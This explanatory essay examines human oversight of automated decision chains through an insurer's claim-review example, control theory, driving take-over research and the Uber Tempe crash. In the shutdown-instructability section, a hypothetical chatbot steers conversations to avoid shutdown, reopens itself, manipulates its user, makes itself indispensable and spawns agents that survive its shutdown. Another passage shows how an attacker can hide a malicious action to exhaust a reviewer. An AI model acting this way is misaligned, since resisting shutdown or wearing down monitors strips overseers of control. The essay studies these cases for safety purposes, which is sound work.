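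When a requirement cannot be fully enforced, the analyst can look for its largest enforceable part. Ramadge and Wonham proved that exactly one such part always exists, although it may be empty. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) reviews a pruning method for finding it. The analyst removes each state from which an uncontrollable event leads somewhere forbidden, along with any state that has become unreachable or a dead end, and repeats this until no such states remain.

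In version A, the first round removes "run, flag" and everything after it. The second round removes "run", because an unstoppable *flag* leads from it to a removed state. Only the empty history is left, and managers can stay there because *run* is controllable. The only policy they can enforce is therefore never to run the batch.

No insurer would adopt that policy, and reviewing claims is still useful despite the result. Eight careful reviewers stop about 24 of the 120 wrong letters on an ordinary day. But whatever the managers permit or prohibit, they can't guarantee a careful review before every letter, so they shouldn't promise patients one.

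The example left out the reviewer's command to release a claim without reading it, and a released claim gets no letter. A supervisor in the original theory can't use this command because it can't force a release. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can force some events, and shows that enforceable policies in the extended theory can still be combined into a single largest one. If the insurer automatically released every unread claim at 17:00, version A would meet the requirement. The insurer would also pay 960 unread claims a day, including about 864 on which it owed nothing.

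### Bringing the letter scheduler inside

Now suppose the analyst includes the scheduler. Changing the boundary doesn't stop any letters by itself, so the insurer also has to switch to version B, where *letter* is controllable and no unstoppable event leads from an unread claim to a forbidden state. If a signature always means a careful review, the insurer can then enforce the requirement by letting no letter go out without a signature.

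The hold has to work until the letter leaves. Ramadge and Wonham assume that a supervisor can disable a controllable event at any time, but a scheduler that draws up its list at 17:30 may not act on a hold placed after that. The analyst can represent this by splitting *letter* into *list*, which someone can stop, and *post*, which nobody can stop once the claim is on the list. The review then has to come before *list*.

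The drawback of version B is the backlog described in the first section. A backlog can build up even in what the theory calls a nonblocking system, meaning one in which every sequence of events can still be extended to a completed task. Version B is nonblocking however long the queue gets, because a claim that has waited for a month could still be reviewed tomorrow.

To include the backlog in the test, the analyst can add an event, *due*, that marks the payment deadline and that nobody can prevent. She can then combine the three hazards from the STPA analysis into stricter requirements: no flagged claim is denied before a careful review, none is paid before one, and *due* does not occur before the patient has an answer.

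Version B fails this test. The date can pass while a flagged claim waits, so pruning removes "run, flag" and then "run", as it did in version A. It also removes the empty history, because the patient has already submitted her claim and the date can pass even if the batch never runs. That leaves no policy, so with eight reviewers the insurer cannot use its commands to guarantee that all three requirements are met.

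Hiring more reviewers could fix this without adding a command. If the insurer can count on having enough reviewers to read every flagged claim on the day of the batch, sequences in which the date passes first are no longer in L, and the requirements become enforceable. An organisation that fails the test can therefore either add a command or change which sequences can occur.

These models grow quickly. For a factory with three machines and a small buffer, Ramadge and Wonham's single supervisor had 96 states and 302 transitions, too many to print. They replaced it with several small supervisors, roughly one for each requirement, which together had the same effect. The insurer's analyst can keep her model small by testing one claim at a time. But the claims compete for the same eight reviewers, and a model of one claim leaves that competition out, so she has to work out separately whether *due*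 can come first.

### What the scheduler can see

Version B still has a weakness, because the requirement is for a careful review but the scheduler detects only a signature. We can split *review* into two events, *careful* and *cursory*. Both end with the same click, so the scheduler registers both as *sign*.

Observability is whether the available signals can distinguish states that call for different commands. Ramadge and Wonham express it with a map, P, from what happens to what the supervisor detects. A requirement is observable if no next event is permitted after one permitted history but possible and forbidden after another that looks the same under P. A supervisor that relies on P can enforce a requirement of the kind tested here exactly if the requirement is both controllable and observable.

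The scheduler cannot distinguish "run, flag, careful" from "run, flag, cursory". The requirement permits a denial letter only after the careful signature, so it isn't observable. The scheduler can either send letters after every signature, including cursory ones, or send none. If nobody can prevent cursory signatures, the scheduler can guarantee the requirement only by never posting a denial, though it can still run the batch and collect the signatures.

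Partial information also makes the best policy harder to define. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) notes that combining two observable policies can produce one that isn't observable. Suppose the insurer could somehow block cursory signatures. Two policies would then work: blocking them and sending letters after the rest, or allowing them and sending no letters. Combining these policies would mean allowing cursory signatures but sending letters only after careful ones, which would again require the scheduler to tell the two apart. The insurer therefore has to choose between the two workable policies, with no mathematical reason to prefer either.

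An overseer with a poor view of the system can sometimes compensate by being cautious. Ramadge and Wonham describe two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, where one crossing goes undetected. To prevent collisions, their supervisor keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section. The vehicles lose some time, but both arrive. The insurer has no such option, because the scheduler can't learn how carefully the reviewer read the claim by holding a signed letter for longer.

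Ramadge and Wonham also consider several supervisors that each see and control part of a system. For each event that sometimes has to be stopped, at least one supervisor must be able to recognise when to stop it and to do so. A reviewer in version B seems to qualify, because she presumably knows when she hasn't read the claim properly and can then withhold her signature.

Treating the reviewer as a supervisor works if the analyst trusts her to act as one. If she is instead part of the controlled process, someone else has to be able to detect a cursory review. Whether the requirement is observable can therefore depend on which side of the boundary the analyst places her. The insurer could try to give the scheduler a better signal, but a timer on the "sign" button, for instance, would stop fast signatures without stopping inattentive ones. Testing whether signatures reflect real reviews is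 a separate task.

### What the person's answer can change

Supervisory control theory covers what people can stop. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by how much a person's answer can change the result. They borrow computability theory's oracle machine, a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the outside source is a person.

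Their main concept is the "real query". A question to the person is a real query if the computation can branch at that point and the branches don't all have the same set of possible outputs. A question whose answer the program ignores doesn't count. Neither does one whose answer sends the program down a different path to the same results. The person may also be able to halt the program with no output, but Chiodo and colleagues don't count halting as one of the possible outputs. This gives them three types of arrangement:

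- **Trivial monitoring:** there are questions but no real queries. The person can let the program finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output.
- **Involved interaction:** there is more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit, and the program does further work between them.

A route planner can be any of these. It might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with her, starting with the departure time.

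This classification is separate from the distinction between a gate and a veto window. In version A, a reviewer who opens a claim can turn a denial into a payment, so her choice is a real query and the arrangement is an endpoint action for that claim. In version B, suppose she can only sign a denial or leave it unsigned. If she doesn't sign, the process produces nothing, so the gate is trivial monitoring. She is necessary in version B, as Baum and Laux would say, but she can't get the patient paid. The insurer could fix that by adding a "pay" button.

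A query can be real even if the person answers it badly. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that the person is correct or consistent, and they allow for someone who flips a coin each morning to decide her moral outlook for the day. A reviewer who has a "pay" button but denies 150 claims in a row without reading them has still answered 150 real queries. The concept is useful for finding out whether software leaves room for human judgment, but an insurer would learn little about its reviewers by counting real queries.

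No one can tell whether a question is a real query by looking at it alone. Chiodo and colleagues imagine a program that has to guess a whole number n, knowing only that n is the sum of two unknown whole numbers, m and k. It asks whether m is even, then whether k is even. The first answer leaves every value of n possible. The second settles whether n is even, so only the second question is a real query. But if the program skipped the first question, the answer to the second would leave every value possible too. An auditor who wants to know whether a reviewer's answer matters therefore has to trace the whole process to its output.

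Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. They argue that with more real queries, the person has more chances to add her own knowledge and learns more about what the program is doing. For example, the insurer's software could ask whether a billing code matches the doctor's notes, then use the answer to rescore the claim. This might catch the errors at the hospital whose codes the updated model misreads.

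But four questions per claim would leave the reviewer 36 seconds for each question, unless the insurer hired more people or flagged fewer claims. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that long interactions can tire people and that answering many small questions may give them little influence overall. They also expect accountability to suffer, because it is harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake after a person and a program have exchanged several answers. Still, the form of the questions matters. They note that 20 yes-or-no questions are much easier to answer than a single question with 2²⁰ options (about a million), although both could lead to the same result.

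### Whether a stop command works

An overseer may have a stop button that does nothing, or one that she never sees a reason to press because the system has misled her. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) consider both possibilities for advanced AI systems, using the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the person doesn't ask it to shut down, or open a new window after she does.

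They model this as a chain of causes. The system acts, the human does or doesn't request shutdown (H = 0 means she does), the system responds, and it either shuts down (S = 0) or continues. The result has some value, U, to the human. A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the analyst sets the request by hand, in the model, instead of waiting for cases where it arises. Whenever there is a request, the system must shut down with probability 1.
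- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, continuing has a lower expected value than shutting down. The system has to behave in a way that ensures this.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. If the system shut down, the expected value to the human would be at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient, cautious system with a vigilant human overseer has an expected value of at least zero for the human. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks for a stop and the system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The system therefore does at least as well overall as one that always stops, and caution means that always stopping is acceptable.

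The insurer has problems with all three conditions. A release at 17:50 that doesn't reach the 17:30 list is a failure of obedience, even though nothing in the chain resists the overseer's commands.

After the vendor's unannounced update, the reviewer fails to be vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, because they calculate expected value from how the system actually behaves, which she doesn't yet know. They describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the system and the human, so the failure isn't necessarily her fault.

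The caution condition isn't met because the insurer can't switch the model off without making patients wait. Carey and Everitt added this condition because a system can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A vigilant overseer would then leave it running, since stopping it would be worse.

They also compare instructability with "shutdown alignment", where a system stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This needs less supervision, and a very good claims model might achieve something like it, but it can fail when people change their minds. In one version of the chatbot example, the system manipulates the user and does the opposite of what she asks, but it has inferred what she really wants and so shuts down at the right times. If she came to want only to be obeyed, the expected value would fall to −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Similarly, an insurer that starts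 covering a test it used to refuse would need a system that follows the new instruction, however well the old one had matched its wishes.

It is unclear how to build a system that meets the full definition. Carey and Everitt examined three earlier proposals and found that each needs strong assumptions. One of them, utility indifference, compensates a system for being shut down so that it gains nothing by avoiding or seeking shutdown. But the system may still create other agents that keep running when it is shut down. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm imposes the three conditions directly, but it requires knowledge of the human's true values. They concede that a designer who knew those values could simply build a system to pursue them.

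The model also has only one human, who makes the request and whose welfare depends on the result. At the insurer, the reviewer makes the request, but the result affects the patient. If value is defined as the insurer sees it, a review team could satisfy the vigilance condition by stopping every letter that might lead to a lawsuit, and still fail many patients.

### A technical specification, and the names for these roles

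ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), turns some of these ideas into guidance for organisations. It covers state observation, transfer of control, uncertainty during transfers, and testing. According to ISO/IEC, controllability can be achieved if a system can represent its states to a controller well enough to be controlled, and can accept and execute the controller's instructions so that its state changes. The controller may be a person or another external agent.

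These two conditions resemble observability and controllability in supervisory control theory, but they are weaker because they don't guarantee that working commands are enough to prevent the harm. Version A could show a reviewer every flagged claim and carry out every release she made in time. It would seem to meet both conditions, yet 960 unread denials would still go out that evening. ISO/IEC's description of controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight" is suitably modest.

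Some of ISO/IEC's vocabulary would help the insurer's analyst. A control point is a part of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as the "release" button. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. The half hour between the 17:30 list and the 18:00 mail run fits that description for any wrongly flagged claim on the list. ISO/IEC also recommends that a state last long enough for people to test it and operate on it, and warns that some side effects are irreversible. For example, if a patient cancels a scan after reading the letter, paying her later won't undo the cancellation.

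The specification treats control as something that makes oversight possible, while other writers use the two words interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to separate them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. In their usage, control is operational and happens before or during the process to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or is a matter of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. Oversight meant to prevent a failure must act through some form of control.

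Whether human review counts as oversight or control depends on where the system ends. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human quality inspectors who remove faulty products. If the system is the line alone, the inspectors oversee its output. If the system includes the inspectors, they are part of its control, because the faulty products have not yet left it. Likewise, the insurer's reviewers oversee the model, whose work ends with a flag, but they help control the claims process, which continues until a letter is sent. Patients' appeals are oversight in either case because they come after the denial.

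Manheim and Homewood say that managers decide how to categorise such a system, and that the decision can affect how they run it. An insurer that classifies its reviewers as "oversight" might be satisfied with a monthly report on their corrections. If it classifies them as "control", it has more reason to ask how many wrong letters they missed today. The distinction is probably most useful for prompting that kind of question. Writers don't always use the terms this way, since Baum and Laux count someone who can intervene in time as an overseer, and even Manheim and Homewood have a category of "active oversight" that includes real-time intervention.

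### Time, tiredness and a wrong model

Ramadge and Wonham's method keeps the order of events but ignores when they happen, and they point to other kinds of model for problems where timing is crucial. The version of the theory used here therefore does not distinguish an overseer with a second to react from one with a week. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues classify the driver's role as trivial monitoring because she could brake or take the wheel. But the car first warned her 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time, so those commands were useless by then.

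The theory also leaves out fatigue. *Review* is the same event at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon, after the reviewer has read 149 other claims. An analyst could use *careful* and *cursory* to represent the difference, but the theory doesn't cover how often each occurs. Chiodo and colleagues, however, allow a person's answers to vary, and cite research in which radiologists' readings of prostate images grew more pessimistic later in the day. They put fatigue, automation bias and short reaction times in a separate list of failures, to use alongside their classification, because the classification can't detect them.

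A second reviewer helps with some of these failures. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can catch a reviewer's slips but can't make up for a lack of understanding. A second reviewer may notice what a tired first reviewer missed, but if neither knows about the vendor's update, both are likely to trust the same wrong flags.

The test also depends on L, the analyst's account of what can happen. Manheim and Homewood stress that controllability requires a known system and enough feedback. These conditions are hard to meet with learned systems. ISO/IEC notes that nobody can entirely determine a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so there may always be states the designers haven't identified. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) addresses the related question of how robust a system is when its real transitions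 differ from those in the model.

This is less serious for the insurer than it sounds, because the model can only flag a claim or pass it, however strange its reasoning. A bad update may produce more wrong flags, but the scheduler can still hold every unsigned letter, because that rule doesn't depend on the flags being right.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents by placing a supervisor between an agent's reasoning and its actions. The supervisor blocks any controllable step that would leave a safe set of states. A supervisor that is both safe and nonblocking exists only if the starting state is in the set that remains after pruning. Designers can leave the agent's reasoning out of the model, but they need a complete enough list of its actions and their effects. That list is harder to write for an agent with many tools than for a program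 that flags claims.

Even the insurer's short list can become outdated. Suppose the vendor adds a feature that alerts hospitals to a likely denial as soon as the model flags a claim. A hospital might then cancel the patient's next appointment. The scheduler would still hold the letter for a signature, and every check on *letter* would pass, because the analyst's model has no event for the new message.

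## Whether the overseer has time to act

A chain can pass the controllability test even if every useful command would come too late, so the analyst needs a second condition:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(effect) ≤ T

The left side is the total time the overseer needs to notice a problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, plus the time before the response takes effect. T is the time from the first usable cue to the last moment when the harm can still be prevented. A cue is usable if the overseer can perceive it and tell from it that she may have to act, so a sensor reading that never reaches her doesn't count.

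In version A of the insurer's process, the cue is the flagged claim on the reviewer's screen. A careful reading takes 12 minutes and the click takes a second, but the release must come before the scheduler's 17:30 list. A reviewer who opens a claim after 17:18 can't finish a careful review in time, however skilled she is.

The vendor's faulty update, which causes 30 wrong flags a day, is harder to catch in time. If the reviewers find a fifth of those errors but don't notice what they have in common, 24 wrong letters still go out each day. If the first usable sign that the model is at fault is a group of successful appeals four weeks later, the insurer will have sent about 480 of those letters by then.

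### How carmakers rate the driver

Car engineers have long had to judge whether a person can react in time. ISO 26262, their main safety standard for electronic systems, defines "controllability" more narrowly than control theory does, as the ability of the people involved to avoid a particular harm by reacting in time. Engineers imagine a fault in a driving situation, such as the power steering cutting out in a bend, and assign it to one of four controllability classes.

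| Class | Name | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage (a sudden jump in the radio's volume, for example) |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The engineers combine this class with ratings for how badly people could be hurt and how often the situation arises. The result determines how rigorously they must develop the electronics. The more they rely on the driver to prevent harm, the less rigorous that development has to be.

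Engineers can test a rating by putting drivers on a track or in a simulator, triggering the fault and counting how many avoid the harm. Under ISO 26262, 20 valid trials, all successful, are adequate support for C2. If only 86% of drivers could cope, all 20 trials would succeed about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore gives 95% confidence that at least 86% can cope, slightly below the 90% in the definition of C2. At the same confidence, engineers would need 29 successes in a row to show 90% and 299 to show the 99% for C1, so they can rarely establish C1 by testing alone. A single failure among the 20 would lower the figure from 86% to 78%.

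These calculations also assume that the volunteers are a random sample of the drivers who will encounter the fault. But unlike a typical commuter, a volunteer in a simulator probably expects something to go wrong.

Automation makes the ratings less reliable. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, points out that the standard's approach relies on a driver who is in the control loop and aware of the situation. That worked even for some new technologies, such as electric cars with a motor in each wheel, where uneven power can make the car turn by itself. Researchers measured how drivers responded, and engineers derived a limit of 30 kW per tonne on the difference between a pair of motors. Above that limit, the car shuts the motors down or adjusts them. The limit is set in advance, based on what a driver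 can handle, and it assumes that she is already steering.

A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, has to watch for moments when the system can't brake hard enough. Monkhouse also gives the example of lane-keeping assistance. A driver who needs the car to nudge her back into her lane probably isn't paying attention to the road, so engineers may have to reconsider whether she could also handle a steering fault.

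### How long it takes to take over

Engineers use the term control transfer for when an automated car hands control back to its driver. Researchers usually use a driving simulator to measure how long this takes. They let the automation drive, present a hazard or a request to take over, and time how long the driver takes to steer, brake or otherwise resume control. The average is around three seconds.

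Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automation in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when they were holding a phone or other device, or doing a visual task. Drivers were also faster if they had already done one take-over in the experiment, so a test that repeats the emergency may underestimate how long drivers would take in practice. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

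A smaller meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that take-over times were about 65% shorter with take-over alerts and about 15% shorter with head-up displays. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) found that what the driver had been doing explained little of the variation in 753 simulated take-overs. The time available, traffic density and repetition had much more influence. One reason these results don't fully agree may be that the 2018 paper looked at crash probability and braking as well as reaction speed, and a driver who reacts quickly can still steer badly.

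The average response time is the wrong number to design for. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the 129 studies, warn that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean and that collisions come from those outliers. Response times also tend to vary more in situations where the average is longer, so adding one second to every average leaves too little margin in the slowest situations.

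Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, give a range of two to 26 seconds for drivers to take back control. The range comes from a 2017 simulator experiment in which Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over when there was no emergency. The slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also want future research to distinguish between whether drivers can take over and whether they feel they need to.

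### The crash in Tempe

In 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator behind the wheel, struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

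| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Classification switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Software plans a path around an unknown object | Still looking down |
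| 1.2 | Software detects an emergency and withholds braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still withholds braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automated driving disengages | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

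Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the danger remained, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed, but only if that would avoid the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber was therefore relying on the operator when the car would do least, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

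An attentive operator wouldn't have needed an alert. The NTSB concluded that she would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that she would probably have seen Herzberg by 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. If she had spotted Herzberg as early as the radar did, she would have had 3.5 seconds to brake.

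Sounding the alert when the delay began would have gained one second. That would probably still have been too late for someone looking at a phone, because she would have had to react first, and the car then needed 2.1 seconds to stop. A useful alert would have had to come while the software's identification of the object was still uncertain, which would have meant more false alarms.

An automatic brake could have worked with less time. The Volvo came with one, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The car could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.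 Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. But in a separate track test, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction.

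The NTSB also listed failures at Uber's self-driving unit that contributed to the crash: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. It traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. The unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, reasoning that a new tablet made it easier to record events. Fortune (2019) noted that General Motors' Cruise used two.

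Uber also had evidence that operators might not watch the road. Cameras filmed them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. When they did, usually after someone had reported a problem, they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody seems to have reviewed any video of the operator in Tempe before the crash.

An analyst who drew the boundary around only the car and its operator could have recommended better software and a more careful operator, but she would have had to include the managers to recommend a second person in the car or regular checks of the video. Before it resumed testing, Uber put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's automatic brake on and removed the one-second delay.

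The criminal cases had a much narrower focus than the NTSB's investigation. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was the only person the courts punished. These outcomes don't strictly contradict the NTSB's findings, because the NTSB looks for causes to prevent future accidents and doesn't assign blame, while a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime.

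In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can blame an accident on a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. She calls this a moral crumple zone. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a related argument, Calvert and colleagues object to making drivers responsible on paper for take-overs they may be psychologically or physically unable to perform.

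An obvious objection is that the operator in Tempe had a real duty and could have fulfilled it. She had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's policy banned phone use, and Arizona law bans watching video while driving. She also had between two and four seconds to respond, far more than the 0.2 seconds after the alert. If the boredom of monitoring frees her of all responsibility, it is hard to see what anyone could ask of a safety driver.

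Both arguments can be right, because the operator and Uber can both be to blame. Judging this requires asking whether an attentive person could have prevented the harm, and whether an ordinary person would stay attentive under the conditions the company set. In Tempe, an attentive person probably could have prevented it, so the operator was partly to blame. But the 18 violations Uber had already found suggest that an ordinary person might not have stayed attentive under its conditions, which makes Uber partly to blame too. The NTSB considers people "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer.

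The insurer's reviewers have a stronger defence than the operator did. If a manager tells eight people to review 1,200 claims carefully in a day, they can't do it however attentive they are, and blaming them for the letters they missed would closely fit Elish's description.

### When cases wait in a queue

The operator in Tempe had one hazard to deal with, but a reviewer with a queue has to divide her time among many claims. Each claim can therefore meet the time condition on its own while most of them go unread.

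In their 2,880 minutes, the eight reviewers can carefully read 240 claims, or 20% of those flagged. If they choose at random, the number of wrong denials they catch is

120 × (240 ÷ 1,200) × a

where a is the share of errors that a careful review finds. If a = 1, they catch 24, which gives a catch rate of 20%. If a = 0.9, they catch about 22. Making each review more accurate can't help much, because at least 96 of the errors are in claims that nobody opens.

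The insurer would gain more by choosing better which claims to review. If it could pick out a fifth of the flagged claims that contained half the errors, the same reviewers could catch 60 errors. But the model's score may be a poor guide for choosing them, because the worst errors could be ones the model makes with high confidence.

The reviewers could also work faster and open all 1,200 claims, spending 2.4 minutes on each. They would catch more errors than with the careful approach if a quick look found more than one error in five. That may well be possible when the mistake is an obvious typing error, but it is less likely when the reviewer has to compare a billing code with several pages of medical notes.

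Hiring for the average day wouldn't be enough either. Forty reviewers can read at most 1,200 claims a day, but a day with 1,300 would need 44. In version A, the extra 100 denials would go out unread, even if the next day was quiet.

### A reviewer who gets tired

These calculations assume that the last review of the day is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption for people who approve the actions of AI coding agents, which can delete files or release software. A program scores each action for risk, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a reviewer. If her reviews get worse as she does more of them, sending her more actions may not always make the system safer.

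Turan gives the reviewer a reliability that depends on ℓ, the number of cases she has already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The overseer's capacity, C, is the largest number of cases at which she still catches every dangerous action. Each case beyond C lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at 45 cases and a 20% chance at 65.

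If the program sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones go through without review. If it sends too many, the reviewer is tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan ran the model on 125 test actions to look for the best compromise between these risks.

| Capacity (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
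|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities in Turan's simulation, reviewing every action is less safe than reviewing about two-thirds or three-quarters of them. Turan says the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve that nobody fitted to real reviewers. He also chose the capacities and the rate of decline, and labelled the actions himself. About two-thirds of the actions were ones a person ought to approve or block, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. For these reasons, an organisation shouldn't copy the 64%.

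The curve also has no term for rest. A reviewer who takes a break after 60 cases is still at 60 when she returns, though a real reviewer might recover. But Turan is too generous in assuming that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Later evidence on how vigilance declines is relevant to the shape of the curve, but the model at least shows what someone would have to measure.

The order of the cases matters too. Under Turan's formula, an extra case can make the reviewer less reliable only on the cases that follow it. If the insurer's reviewers took flagged claims at random, each additional review would therefore add to the expected number of errors caught, even late in the day. But safety would fall if routine cases pushed the doubtful ones further back. The insurer has a batch of claims, so it could put the doubtful ones first, but someone who approves an agent's actions as they arrive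 usually can't reorder them.

Turan simulates an attacker who hides a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the program sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the program sends 26%, the attack doesn't start to work until after about 100 harmless actions. The lower rate delays the attack, but a patient attacker can still wear the reviewer out.

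The insurer could face a similar flood without an attacker if the vendor's next update wrongly flagged another 1,200 claims a day. The reviewers could still read only 240 carefully, which would now be 10% of the flags. If they chose at random and never tired, they would release 132 wrongly flagged claims, more than five times as many as before. A manager who looked only at that number might think the reviewers were doing unusually well, even though 1,188 wrong denials would go out at 18:00.

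## How displays and controls mislead operators

The operator in Tempe missed the hazard because she was looking down. But operators can also make mistakes while paying close attention, if a display gives them a false picture or a control does something they don't expect. After the vendor's faulty update, the insurer's screens looked the same as they had the week before, so even a reviewer with plenty of time and a working release button had no reason to doubt the flag and could have left a payable claim unreleased.

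Sorting these interface failures by what breaks helps because the repairs can conflict. An insurer can fix a missing signal by adding an alert, but a reviewer who already sees nine warnings per claim needs fewer of them. The examples in this table come from the insurer, with some invented details added.

| What breaks | What the reviewer believes | What is true | Command that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
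| A needed signal is missing | Flags from this hospital are as reliable as ever | The updated model misreads the hospital's billing code | She leaves payable claims unreleased |
| A signal is misleading | "Confidence 97%" means that 97 in 100 such flags are right | The figure measures how closely the claim resembles past denials | She lets the denial stand without opening the medical notes |
| Too many signals compete | The main problem is a missing referral date, the first of nine warnings | The eighth warning points to a mistyped billing code | She writes to the hospital about the date and doesn't release the claim |
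| The operator doesn't know which mode or station is in control | A colleague is handling the claim | The colleague has handed it back | Neither of them releases it |
| A control doesn't do what its label suggests | "Release" stops the denial letter | After 17:30 it only changes the status on her screen | She clicks it at 17:50 instead of phoning the mail room |

A decision chain can provide all the information its overseer needs and still leave her unaware of what is happening, because she has to find the right signal and interpret it. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain each involved several failures of this kind.

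### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Both aircraft had a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail.

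According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the stabilizer if a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors measured an angle of attack above a threshold. One faulty sensor could therefore set it off. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

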